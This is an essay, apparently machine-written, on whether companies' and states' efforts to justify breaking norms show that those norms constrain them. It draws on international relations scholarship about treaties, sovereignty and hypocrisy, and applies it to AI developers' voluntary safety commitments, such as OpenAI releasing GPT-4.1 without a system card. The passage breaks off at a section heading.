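# Does effortful justification of norm violations show that AI norms constrain?

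## What would it mean for a norm to constrain an AI developer or a state?

States and AI companies publicly endorse rules for their own conduct, and when they sometimes break those rules, they often argue that the act was allowed. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about what such arguments show, mostly when writing about treaties, wars and weapons. The same disagreement now bears on AI, where many of the rules are companies' voluntary promises.

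On 14 April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its GPT-4.1 language models without the safety report, or system card, that usually accompanies its releases. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to an extract reproduced in AllSides (2025). The company argued that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Eleven months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, OpenAI had joined other developers in promising to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. That pledge, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), applies only to frontier models, meaning those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". OpenAI's explanation fits that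 wording fairly well.

OpenAI's argument that the model fell outside its promise may be evidence that the promise influenced the company, since a company indifferent to its promises would arguably not bother to make such an argument. But the argument was only one sentence long, and OpenAI still published no report. We cannot tell from this episode alone whether the promise made a difference to what OpenAI did. To weigh the two readings, we need to know what it would mean for such a promise to have force.

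### The terms

A *norm* is a shared standard of how a given kind of actor ought to behave, whether or not it is written into law. This follows *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), which defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". A definition is needed because, as *What Isn't a Norm?* (2019) notes, scholars who use the word now rarely say what they mean by it.

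A *commitment* is a public statement by a company or state that it will follow a rule. A company can make a commitment even if nobody else in its industry accepts the rule. Norms, however, can also apply to companies that never committed to them. It is unclear, for example, whether AI developers share a norm of publishing a safety report with each major model, or whether several of them have merely made similar promises.

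A *justification* is a public argument that an act apparently against a norm was permitted, excused or required. States do this often enough that *Rhetorical Adaptation and Resistance to International Norms* (2017) treats it as a separate response from obeying or rejecting a norm, one in which the accused state uses the content of the norm to resist the charge. OpenAI's statement about GPT-4.1 is a very short justification. A *pretext* is a stated reason that is not the reason for which the actor acted. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had skipped the report to save staff time. "Not a frontier model" would then be a pretext, even if it were true and a sound reading of the pledge, so showing that a stated reason is accurate does not show that the actor acted on it.

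*Hypocrisy* is publicly endorsing a norm while acting against it. Scholars speak of *organized hypocrisy* when a whole community endorses a norm and keeps violating it. A charge of hypocrisy presupposes a violation, so it fails if OpenAI was right about the scope of its promise. *Decoupling* is the separation of an organisation's stated rules from its daily conduct. *Ritual compliance* is performing the visible forms of a norm, such as reports and explanations, without changing the conduct that the norm is about. For example, a developer could publish every system card on time after deciding to release each model whatever the tests found. It would break no promise to publish, but the reports would not affect its conduct. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn of something close to this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, where they write that a public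 commitment can create an illusion of significant action by a company that changes nothing.

### Existence, price and constraint

Someone who says a norm "matters" may mean that the norm exists, that breaking it has consequences for the violator, or that it changes behavior. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for the others.

A norm exists when enough actors share the judgement behind it. Finnemore and Sikkink look for it in the disapproval that people express when it is breached and in the reasons that actors give one another. They deliberately keep this separate from any change in behaviour. If obedience were the test of whether a norm exists, nobody could ask whether the norm affects obedience.

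A norm can constrain an actor by making it lose something, such as money or standing, if it breaks the norm. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argue in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a government stakes its reputation when it joins a treaty, and loses part of that reputation if it reneges. Breaking an AI pledge can also damage a company's reputation. Nolan reported that sixty British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust" after it was late with a safety report. It is unclear how much such a letter harms a company the size of Google.

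An actor can also expect bad consequences for breaking a norm and still act as it would have without the norm. A norm can constrain behavior even when breaking it has no visible consequences, because some norms are so familiar that nobody considers breaking them or comments when others comply. An excuse is fairly direct evidence that the speaker believes other people hold the standard. How much it also shows about the consequences of a breach, or about whether the norm constrains behavior, is disputed.

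### Constraint as a counterfactual

A norm *constrains* an actor when the actor does something it would not have done without the norm. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, applies this idea to treaties. If a treaty constrains, then, other things equal, a state that signed would have complied less had it not signed, or a state that did not sign would have complied more had it signed. The change can be small, such as a developer delaying a release by a month or running one test it would otherwise have skipped. An observer sees only what happens with the norm in place and has to infer what would have happened without it.

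A single violation therefore does not refute a norm. A norm is a standard for what actors ought to do, so breaking it doesn't disprove it, just as a speeding driver doesn't disprove the speed limit. Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue in *Why norms rarely die* that even serious challenges to core international norms seldom destroy them. A violation shows that the norm failed to prevent one act, but the norm may still constrain the actor if the actor breaks it less often, or more narrowly, than it otherwise would. For example, a developer is constrained, if imperfectly, when it leaves out the report for one minor model but publishes reports for five larger ones that it would rather have kept quiet about.

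One act of compliance proves just as little. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on the pledges they had made to the White House. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which firms have an obvious commercial reason to do. Fourteen got full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, often because they made no models that produce either. The companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69.0%, while those that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the pledges better. If so, the scores partly reflect which companies chose to sign early.

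Von Stein calls this screening, and her case shows how large it can be. States that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise, among other things, not to restrict payments for current international transactions. In her data, which run from 1967 to 1997 and cover up to 133 countries, signatories had restrictions in place in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations, or 26%. For non-signatories the figure was 1,326 of 1,746, or 76%. That is a gap of 50 percentage points, and it has two parts:

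*observed gap = (what signatories do, compared with what they would have done unsigned) + (what signatories would have done unsigned, compared with what non-signatories do)*

Only the first part is constraint, and the second is screening. There was good reason to suspect screening, since the Fund usually urged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before they signed. An earlier study by Beth Simmons, which allowed for measurable differences between countries, had put the effect of signing at up to 27 points. Von Stein tried to allow for unmeasured differences as well, such as a government's attachment to liberal economic policy, and her model put the effect at about 13. She concluded that the commitment itself did little to constrain countries.

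Simmons and Hopkins replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. The governments that sign are those that expect to comply, and after signing they try harder than others to avoid lapsing because their reputation is at stake. On this view, the treaty may also have caused the improvement before signing, if governments were preparing for a promise they meant to keep. Simmons and Hopkins also reran von Stein's model with and without its correction for selection. For countries one year past their last restriction, the correction lowered the estimate only from about 16 points to 13. They traced most of the remaining disagreement to how each model handled the passage of time.

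The reply seems right on the logic, and it doesn't change the practical lesson. These estimates are not strictly comparable with the raw gap, but none comes near 50 points, so anyone who judged the treaty by its signatories' good behaviour would have greatly overestimated its effect. That case had three decades of data and well over a thousand observations on each side. The record for AI pledges is a few years long, and most of the leading developers signed, which leaves few similar companies to compare them with.

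### Why an actor might obey

The definition of constraint does not specify a motive. Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), gives three reasons why an actor might obey a rule. The first is *coercion*, where the actor fears punishment by whoever enforces the rule. The second is *self-interest*, where it calculates that obeying is to its advantage. The third is *legitimacy*, where it believes that it ought to obey, whatever the rule's actual merits.

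Fear of punishment, self-interest and a belief that the norm is right can each lead to constraint. One developer may publish a safety report because a regulator would otherwise fine it, another because business customers have come to expect the report, and another because its managers think it wrong to release a model without one. The norm constrains all three if none of them would have published without it. It doesn't constrain a company that would have published anyway because the report is also useful advertising. Self-interest counts as constraint only when the norm changes what is in the company's interest, for example because customers would punish a breach.

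Motive matters more for how long compliance is likely to last. Hurd expects a system that rests on coercion to show little compliance when the enforcer is not looking. Self-interested actors keep recalculating and are ready to leave the system once an alternative serves them better. When an actor accepts a rule as legitimate, obeying becomes a habit and breaking the rule takes deliberation. Hurd adds that such a rule shapes what the actor wants, so that it feels no conflict between its interests and its obligations. The norms that constrain most may therefore leave few excuses for researchers to study, because nobody inside the organisation ever proposed the violation.

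### The kinds of AI commitment

Companies have made promises about AI in joint pledges and in policies of their own. Fifteen signed the White House commitments in 2023, and Apple followed in 2024. The eight commitments include testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting models from theft, but there is no monitoring and no penalty for failure. Wang and colleagues gave the companies an average score of 53%, based on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. A voluntary G7 code, which Google and others agreed to follow in October 2023, also asks for public reporting (Nolan and Kahn, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025). The sixteen organisations that first joined the Seoul pledge in May 2024 undertook to publish safety frameworks and to give public reasons if their approach later changed, so explaining a change can be part of keeping the promise. A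 frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. It may also set conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median was 18%, and the highest score was Anthropic's, at 34%. Most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, so they will seldom have to justify not taking those steps.

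Governments have passed laws on AI and issued declarations about their own intentions. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks. Providers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Both laws attach legal consequences to documents that the companies write themselves. Declarations are much looser. In the Seoul Declaration (published by the Australian government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024), leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirm their "common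 dedication to fostering international cooperation and dialogue" on AI. It is hard to name an act that would plainly break that promise.

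## Why do scholars read excuses as a sign that a rule has force?

Making an excuse takes some trouble. It draws attention to the act and gives critics a claim they can check. Many scholars of international relations treat that trouble as a clue, since a government that thought a rule meant nothing could break it and keep quiet. The reasoning from the excuse to the force of the rule usually appears in pieces, with one author defending the beginning and another the end. Put together, it has four premises:

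1. An actor that appears to have broken a norm works to justify the act in public.
2. The actor would not take this trouble unless it believed that others hold the norm and would make it pay for an unexcused breach.
3. Those others accept only some justifications.
4. When the actor cannot find a justification they would accept, it sometimes gives up the act or changes it.

*Conclusion:* the norm constrains the actor.

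We can check premise 1 by reading what the actor said. Premise 2 is harder to check because it concerns what the actor believes. Governments and companies employ lawyers and press officers to produce explanations, so a short excuse may be routine. Effort matters because a long legal brief that answers the charge point by point is harder to dismiss as routine. Only premise 4 concerns a change in conduct, and it needs its own evidence because it comes close to assuming the conclusion.

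### Excuses as evidence that a norm exists

Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie gave an early version of the argument in 1986, in a critique of how their colleagues studied international regimes, the arrangements through which governments coordinate in areas such as trade and money. Researchers tended to look for norms in behaviour, as if norms were forces that caused it. Kratochwil and Ruggie objected that a norm does not cause an act the way a bullet through the heart causes death. People may follow a norm, use it to justify themselves or ignore it. Whether a norm survives being broken depends partly on how the community judges those who break it.

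Kratochwil and Ruggie therefore wanted researchers to treat what violators say, such as pleas for understanding and admissions of guilt, and how others respond as evidence about the norm. They thought researchers might learn more about a regime's health from these exchanges than from behaviour alone. Behaviour would be enough only where violations were "widespread, persistent, and unexcused".

Kratochwil and Ruggie's example was France, which took emergency measures against imports after the unrest of May 1968. France asked for sympathy and understanding from its partners in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that then governed much of world trade. It got both, although Kratochwil and Ruggie thought neither the facts nor GATT law supported its case. Other scholars had seen the episode as a sign of cynicism and decay, but Kratochwil and Ruggie thought it showed what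 a regime is, because both sides treated the restrictions as a lapse that needed pardon. That seems a fair reading of what the governments thought about the rule. But France still restricted imports, and nothing in the exchange indicates that it restricted them less than it would have without GATT.

Later uses of the argument often leave out how other states respond to an excuse. An excuse is different evidence depending on whether other states accept it after scrutiny, ridicule it, or let it pass because the speaker is powerful. Kratochwil and Ruggie acknowledged that power can affect these exchanges and that speakers can manipulate words. They asked only that researchers handle such evidence as carefully as any other.

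Finnemore and Sikkink used the idea to find norms. They point out that researchers can't observe norms directly, any more than they can observe interests or threats. But norms prompt people to justify their actions, and researchers can study those justifications as evidence. For example, the United States explained why it felt compelled to keep using land mines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that without a norm against mines, it would have had no need to explain their use, or even mention it.

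The land mine example helps to show that the norm existed, but it is a poor example of constraint, since the United States was explaining why it would go on using the mines. The method is also biased toward norms that are still "emerging," as Finnemore and Sikkink call the one against land mines, because fully absorbed norms provoke little comment and so should produce fewer excuses. An emerging norm is strong enough that a government feels it must justify breaking it, but too weak to stop it.

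The International Court of Justice made a similar argument about states in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). Nicaragua had sued the United States in 1984 over its support for the contras, an armed movement fighting the Nicaraguan government, and over attacks that included the mining of Nicaraguan ports. The United States replied that it was helping Nicaragua's neighbours to defend themselves, which would fall under an exception to the rule against using force. The court concluded in paragraph 186 that when a state defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions within a rule, "the significance of that attitude is to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not the exception covers what the state did.

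The Court said this while deciding whether the ban on force belonged to customary international law. Customary law arises from the general practice of states, together with their belief that the law requires the practice. The Court held that such a practice can exist despite frequent wars, as long as states generally conform and treat departures as breaches rather than as the beginning of a new rule. A state that pleads self-defence treats its use of force as needing an exception, so its plea supports the ban.

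Paragraph 186 is therefore about whether a rule exists in law, not whether the rule led the United States to do any less in Nicaragua. The US Congress had set aside money for the operations in 1983, and the United States made its legal argument while continuing the policy. The Court also said that states' declared recognition of a rule was not enough even to establish that it existed in law, and that their practice had to confirm it.

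These three versions give good support to the part of premise 2 about belief, which is that actors who make excuses usually think others hold the norm. Showing that the norm constrains these actors also requires explaining how having to justify an act could change it.

### Having to sound principled

The social theorist Jon Elster (2000), in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies*, offers an explanation that applies even to thoroughly selfish people, which he calls the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". A delegate who cares only about his own region cannot expect to win over delegates with no stake in the matter by saying so, so he looks for a principle that leads to the result he wants. Damele, in *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*, applies the idea to the making of Italy's postwar constitution and describes it as essentially a rhetorical move in which the speaker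 needs only to appear impartial.

In *Alchemies of the Mind*, Elster (1997) argues that disguising their motives changes what people do, not only what they say, because there are limits on how they can disguise them. Under the *consistency constraint*, a speaker who invokes a principle today and its opposite tomorrow looks like an opportunist and suffers for it. Under the *imperfection constraint*, a principle that matches the speaker's interest at every point is too blatant to convince anyone, so the speaker has to choose one that fits less well.

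Suppose a delegate wants public money for the coal mines in his region, so he proposes aid for every region that has lost a tenth of its jobs. When a rival region loses that many jobs because its textile mills close, he has to vote for aid there too to stay consistent, even though he never cared about fairness. He could have avoided this by limiting the aid to regions that mine coal and lie north of a certain river, but then everyone would have seen that he was favoring his own region.

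Elster's historical evidence comes from two assemblies that wrote constitutions. His 1995 essay, *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, mainly contrasts Philadelphia in 1787, where delegates met in secret, with France in 1789 to 1791, where they debated in public. The French speakers argued without exception in terms of the public interest. The Americans argued well but also bargained hard, most notably over a deal between the slave-holding and commercial states.

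Publicity affected votes as well as speeches. Radical French deputies insisted on voting by roll call, which allowed them to circulate lists of their opponents' names in Paris. Many deputies spoke and voted against their convictions out of fear. Elster thinks this fear did much to defeat the proposals for a second chamber of parliament and an absolute royal veto.

The French votes are evidence that publicity can change conduct, but they are weaker evidence for a civilising force, since a frightened deputy would have changed his vote even if nobody had asked him for a reason. The Philadelphia convention is more helpful. James Madison later explained that delegates who had taken a position in public would have felt bound by consistency to keep it, while in secret they could change their minds. The delegates were experienced politicians, and they took this constraint seriously enough to meet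 in secret to avoid it.

Madison's remark also suggests that the pressure to be consistent holds people to whatever they have said, including a bad excuse. Proponents of this mechanism tend to overlook this problem. A government that has publicly defended one breach may find it harder to admit a mistake and easier to repeat the act using the same argument.

Both of Elster's constraints also weaken when principles are easy to find, as Elster had already noticed in wage bargaining. A passage quoted in *Alchemies of the Mind* puts the number of plausible-sounding norms in such bargaining "well into three figures", so only an unlucky or inept group would fail to find one that justified a larger share.

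Shannon (2000), in *Norms are What States Make of Them*, bases a general objection on this point. Leaders who want to do something forbidden face a conflict between their wishes and social constraints. They resolve it by interpreting the norm, or the situation, so that the violation looks acceptable. Shannon calls this motivated bias, and it need not involve lying, since the leaders may persuade themselves first. Such interpretations are easier when a norm contains more conditions and when those conditions are vaguer.

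Shannon's case is the American invasion of Panama in December 1989. President George H. W. Bush gave several reasons for it, including the safety of Americans in Panama, the defence of democracy and the fight against drug trafficking. The first reason is a claim of self-defence, which everyone accepts as an exception to the ban on force, though its limits are disputed. Because Bush had so many arguments available, the need to give one was unlikely to stop the invasion.

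Negotiators sometimes build in such vagueness deliberately. Damele describes how Italy's Communists and Christian Democrats disagreed about whether the constitution should declare marriage indissoluble. They settled on calling the family a "natural society", which each side could interpret in its own way. Any party can later use a rule worded like this to excuse its conduct.

Shannon's objection is partly compatible with the argument, because Shannon expects a state to be constrained when it cannot plausibly claim an exemption. The need to justify would then restrain states under clear rules but do little under vague ones. This prediction is useful only if we judge how plausible an exemption was before looking at what the state did, since the theory could never be proved wrong if we called an exemption plausible because the state went ahead.

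Vague rules can also become clearer as people use them. When the United States pleaded collective self-defence in the Nicaragua case, the Court spelled out what that defence requires. The state under attack must declare that it has been attacked and ask for help, and supplying weapons to rebels does not by itself amount to an armed attack. The UN Charter also obliges states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council, and the Court treated the lack of a report as a possible sign that a state did not believe its own excuse. The next government to plead collective self-defence therefore had a narrower exception to use if it cared about the Court's view, though the United States had already rejected the Court's authority over the case.

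### Running out of answers

Elster describes speakers who are bound by their own words, but opponents can also hold speakers to what they have said. Frank Schimmelfennig used this idea in 2001 to explain why the European Union agreed to admit the formerly communist countries of central and eastern Europe. Several member states expected to lose from enlargement, because the newcomers were poor and would compete for farm and regional subsidies, and any one of these states could have blocked it. Supporters reminded them that the Community had for decades presented itself as a project for all of Europe's democracies. The reluctant governments could not openly refuse without appearing to betray that idea, so they gave way.

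Schimmelfennig calls this *rhetorical entrapment*, in which an actor's past statements, even if made for selfish reasons, leave it no respectable way to refuse. The case is stronger evidence for premise 4 than anything about land mines, because governments did something they had not wanted to do. How much of the result came from argument is still open to dispute. Some powerful members, Germany above all, had their own interests in enlargement. The reluctant states also won long transition periods for farm payments and the movement of workers, which reduced what they had to give up.

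Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson set out in 2007 how such a contest might work, using a deliberately simple model. It has a claimant who wants a change of policy, an opponent who resists it, and a public whose support both of them need. It runs as follows:

1. The claimant makes an argument with two parts. The *frame* describes the situation, and the *implication* is the policy that supposedly follows from it.
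2. The opponent decides whether to accept or reject each part. If it accepts both, the dispute is over. If it accepts the frame alone, the two sides argue about what the frame requires. If it rejects the frame, it has to offer another description of the situation, even if it can live with the policy.
3. The public judges the reply. It will tolerate only arguments that draw on ideas it already recognises, which limits what the opponent can say.
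4. If the opponent has no tolerable reply left, it has to endorse the claimant's position in public. Krebs and Jackson call this *rhetorical coercion*.

Krebs and Jackson look only at what each side can sustain in public, leaving private motives aside because observers cannot see them. Their model does not require anyone to be persuaded. One of their examples is the Druze, an Arabic-speaking minority in Israel whose men serve in the army. Druze leaders argued that citizens who have the same duties deserve the same treatment. Israeli politicians who praised military service as the mark of a good citizen had trouble answering that argument.

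In this model, an actor who makes an excuse usually accepts the frame but denies the implication, agreeing that the rule is a good one but arguing that it does not forbid this act. If the public tolerates the excuse, the coercion has failed. The model therefore gives a reason to think that having to argue can restrain an actor, but also a reason not to count a successful excuse as restraint.

Lee Seymour questioned whether opponents get trapped so easily. In a 2014 study of diplomacy over Darfur, the region of western Sudan where mass killing began in 2003, Seymour borrowed the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit", which means talk by someone who does not care whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the facts, such a speaker can agree with every accusation and appeal without feeling bound by having agreed. Entrapment depends on speakers facing consequences for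 what they say, and Seymour argues that dissembling can remove those consequences.

In September 2004, for example, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Senate that genocide had taken place in Darfur. A treaty obliges states to prevent and punish genocide, and campaigners had hoped that using the word would force the American government to act. But Powell added that the finding dictated no new action. In Krebs and Jackson's terms, the United States conceded the frame but denied the implication, and it got away with this, at least for the moment.

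Defenders of entrapment have two decent replies. First, their model requires a public that follows the issue and can tell whether policy has changed, and few American voters could easily check what their government was doing about a war in Sudan. Second, an admission may take time to have an effect. The Bush administration strongly opposed the International Criminal Court, yet in March 2005 it abstained and let the Security Council refer Darfur to that court. It would have had trouble explaining a veto after calling the killings genocide. That sequence fits entrapment, though pressure from allies could have produced the same abstention. Seymour's objection does seem to establish that talk alone doesn't trap a speaker. Someone has to bring up the statement later and demand that the speaker act on it.

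### What hypocrisy costs a powerful state

Finnemore (2009), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, offers a reason why even a state that nobody can punish might care about such demands. She asks why a unipole, a state with far more power than any rival, so often fails to get its way. She argues that ruling by force takes a lot of resources, and that a unipole does better if other states regard its leadership as legitimate. It therefore explains its power in terms of principles and builds institutions around them. Other states can then hold it to those principles. A little hypocrisy helps the unipole reconcile its ideals with its interests, but too much makes other states less willing to defer to it, which makes leading harder.

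On this account, excuses protect an asset by keeping a breach from looking like contempt for the principle. When no excuse will do that, the state has a reason to hold back. A breach is also riskier when others can prove it. Chelsea Manning leaked American government secrets in 2010, and Edward Snowden did so in 2013. Farrell (2013), writing with Finnemore, argues in *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* that such leaks were dangerous less because they revealed new information than because they confirmed, with documents, what Washington was doing, which made hypocrisy harder to get away with.

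Polansky (2024), in *Hypocrisy Is Not a Real Problem in World Politics*, doubts that there is much of an asset to protect. Polansky grants that Finnemore's claim is plausible, but objects that she does not show what the harm is or trace it to other states' perceptions of hypocrisy. Polansky finds little evidence that American hypocrisy decided whether countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America joined the United States in backing Ukraine against Russia, or that it would have outweighed their material interests, though it is often cited as a reason they did not join. People also rarely complain about hypocrisy when a policy succeeds, so the harm from a failed policy can easily be mistaken for harm from hypocrisy.

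This is a serious objection, and the burden of proof is on those who say that hypocrisy has consequences. But Polansky asks whether hypocrisy was decisive, and a norm can constrain a government even when it wasn't. If a government cuts back an operation by a tenth to keep its story credible, the norm has constrained it, even if no ally would have deserted it over the remaining nine-tenths.

Premise 2 also concerns how much actors expect a breach to hurt them. Governments that overestimate how much others care about hypocrisy may still restrain themselves, at least until they learn otherwise from experience. Surveys can test part of this by measuring whether people punish a breach less when it comes with a good excuse.

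American diplomats say that they want to uphold a "rules-based order" and do not want to contain China. Polansky, a sceptic, thinks they could hardly announce that their policy was to hold China down at all costs, which implies that some reasons cannot be given in public. That concession covers only what diplomats say, however, and they could still pursue such a policy under a politer description.

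### The premise that carries the weight

Few people in this debate deny that states justify themselves, or that they believe somebody is listening. Whether listeners accept only some justifications depends on the rule, as Shannon argues, and on how closely they pay attention. But all of this could be true even in the world of organized hypocrisy that Stephen Krasner describes. The conclusion therefore also depends on premise 4, that an actor that can't find an acceptable justification sometimes gives up the act or changes it.

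An excuse is poor evidence for that premise, because the actor went ahead with the act and found an excuse for it. Better evidence would be a plan that officials dropped when their lawyers could not defend it, or an operation they scaled back until the excuse covered it. Such cases are harder to find, since an actor that holds back has nothing to explain. The useful comparison for OpenAI's statement about GPT-4.1 is what the company does when it wants to skip a safety report for a model that is plainly at the frontier.

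## Can everyone endorse a rule that changes little?

A government may care what others think of its excuses and still do what it had planned. Stephen Krasner, a scholar of international relations, thought that rulers had treated sovereignty in roughly this way for centuries. He called the pattern organized hypocrisy, a term he took from research on organisations such as companies and town councils. That research explains why an actor might work hard at a justification that has no effect on its conduct.

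### Rules as ceremony

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations have many of their departments, plans and procedures because outsiders expect them, rather than for efficiency, which was the usual explanation. A school with certified teachers and an approved curriculum looks like a proper school, so it gets money and pupils whether or not the teaching is any good.

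However, the expected structure can get in the way of the work. Organisations then decouple the two by keeping the structure, letting staff work as they see fit, and avoiding inspections that would expose the gap. Meyer and Rowan noted that hospitals tend to ignore cure rates and that schools play down measures of what pupils learn. Decoupling doesn't require a pretext, because people inside the organisation assume in good faith that their colleagues are doing their jobs.

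Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organisation theorist, was more interested in demands that no single action can satisfy. Suppose some residents want their council to build a road through a wood, and others want it to protect the wood. The council can't do both, but it can also make speeches and pass resolutions, so it might adopt a plan for protecting woodland and then build the road. Brunsson treats talk, decisions and actions as separate outputs, each of which can satisfy a different group. He describes rituals as processes that an organisation keeps "for purposes of demonstration or display to the outside world" (quoted in Lipson, 2002, in *Peacekeeping*).

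He expected more hypocrisy from some organisations than from others. A factory survives by making something efficiently, and talk that doesn't match action only confuses its staff. Inconsistency is part of a parliament's job, because it has to reflect the conflicting wishes of the people it represents. Most organisations are a mixture of the two. Lipson adds that hypocrisy is more likely where there is no accepted way to measure how well an organisation performs its task. A company that sells AI models resembles the factory in much of its work, since customers can see whether a model is useful, but outsiders find it far harder to judge how well the company controls dangerous capabilities. On this theory, we should expect more decoupling in its safety procedures than in its products.

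Brunsson later went further, arguing that talk can compensate for action in the opposite direction. The council that has just adopted a woodland plan may find it easier to build the road, because its critics have already won something. If Brunsson is right, a long and careful justification may help allow the actor to go ahead, which makes it harder to read excuses as a sign of constraint.

### Krasner's argument about sovereignty

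Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, applied these ideas to the norm that no outsider may exercise authority inside a state's territory. People often trace this norm to the Peace of Westphalia of 1648. Krasner thinks the treaties had almost nothing to do with it, and credits two eighteenth-century writers, Christian Wolff and the Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel.

Krasner starts from two ways of making a decision, which he takes from James March and Johan Olsen. Under a *logic of appropriateness*, a ruler asks what someone in that position is supposed to do. Under a *logic of consequences*, the ruler asks which option will bring the best results. Often both questions have the same answer, and Krasner accepts that much international conduct fits the sovereignty norm. When the answers differ, he argues, rulers usually follow the logic of consequences.

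One reason is that norms conflict, so a ruler who breaks one can often cite another. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union and the Western powers endorsed both non-intervention (Principle VI) and human rights (Principle VII). When Western governments criticised Soviet repression, they denied that they were interfering in Soviet affairs, saying that non-intervention only ruled out attempts to dictate to other countries. Rulers also answer to people at home, who may not share foreign governments' norms.

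Strong states can also impose terms they would not accept themselves. After the First World War, the victors made Poland and other new or enlarged states sign detailed guarantees for their minorities. They accepted no such obligations toward the Irish under British rule or Black and Asian people in the United States.

A court can decide which of two conflicting rules applies within a country, but no authority can reliably do this between states. A government can reject the court that tries, as the United States did in the Nicaragua case. A ruler who wants to break the sovereignty norm can therefore cite other principles, and usually nobody has the authority to rule that they don't apply. Rulers keep endorsing the norm because it is useful to them, but they still break it when that is more useful.

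### The Greek debt

Greece is one of Krasner's fullest examples. Britain, France and Russia recognised it as an independent state in 1832. They also chose its form of government and its king, a Bavarian prince who was still a minor. To get a loan of 60 million francs, Greece had to promise that its treasury would pay the year's interest and repayments before anything else. In 1838 a French administrator took charge of all Greek finances.

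Greece defaulted on the loan, which made it hard to borrow again for decades. When it resumed heavy borrowing after 1878, it pledged particular revenues to its lenders, including customs duties at Athens and Piraeus and the income from state monopolies on salt, matches and playing cards. An 1887 loan gave lenders the right to set up a company to supervise the revenues that secured it.

Ten years later Greece lost a war with Turkey over Crete and could pay neither its foreign debts nor the indemnity that Turkey demanded. Germany and France pressed for an international commission to control the revenues that would pay for both. Greece agreed once it was clear that it could get no new money otherwise. The commission had one member from each major power and absolute control over the revenues it selected. A member of the Greek parliament argued that the arrangement suspended the country's independence.

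The sovereignty norm did not keep foreigners out of the Greek treasury, but it may have affected how they gained access. Greece formally agreed to the commission, and the commissioners had diplomatic status, which is a status for foreigners in another country. Britain, which had been more sympathetic to Greek autonomy, accepted the commission only after Greece had. But this is weak evidence, and Britain's hesitation might have had nothing to do with principle.

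Krasner acknowledges that he chose his cases of lending and minority protection because they involved violations, so they cannot show how common violations are. He therefore also looked at the major peace settlements from Westphalia to the 1995 Dayton accords for Bosnia. Every settlement breached some state's autonomy, and each time the powers invoked a competing principle, such as religious peace or the balance of power.

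This is better evidence, though peace settlements are an unusually hard test for the norm, since one side has often just lost a war. They also don't show how many more interventions there would have been without the norm. Krasner has shown that rulers often break it and can usually cite a principle when they do. That undermines the inference that rulers who offer an excuse are restrained by the norm, but it leaves open whether the norm restrains anyone at other times.

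Krasner sometimes sounds more certain than this. He ended his 1999 book on sovereignty by claiming that "clubs can always be trump". Keohane (2010), in *Stephen Krasner*, contrasts that line with the many places where Krasner gives institutions and ideas a larger role. Lipson points out that in Brunsson's version, by contrast, the demands of legitimacy and effective action coexist, and neither permanently overrides the other. Brunsson's version seems the better guide to organisations that depend on outside support, because they cannot ignore either demand for long.

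### Peacekeepers with incompatible instructions

The United Nations is such an organisation, and Lipson uses its peacekeeping in the 1990s to test whether the idea works outside Krasner's subject. Peacekeepers are supposed to have the consent of the warring parties, remain impartial and use force only in self-defence. After the failures in Bosnia, Somalia and Rwanda, many people concluded that an effective mission sometimes has to depart from these principles, by acting against a party that threatens the mission or using force to protect civilians.

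The UN needs support from governments that want results and must also look faithful to the norms of peacekeeping. It can partly meet both needs by decoupling its doctrine from its operations. Lipson presents the case as a first check of the theory's plausibility and finds preliminary support. If the theory is right, hypocrisy helps the UN keep both its missions and its norms, when it might otherwise have to give up one of them.

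Lipson also notes that Krasner's account of rulers is hard to apply to an organisation. A ruler is one person who says one thing and does another. The UN has a Secretary-General, a Security Council, a peacekeeping department and member states, and it is unclear which of them would be the hypocrite. Likewise, a company's safety staff may sincerely believe the justification they write, while managers elsewhere decide on the release for other reasons. The writers' sincerity would therefore not show that the norm had constrained the company.

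### Five centuries of reasons for war

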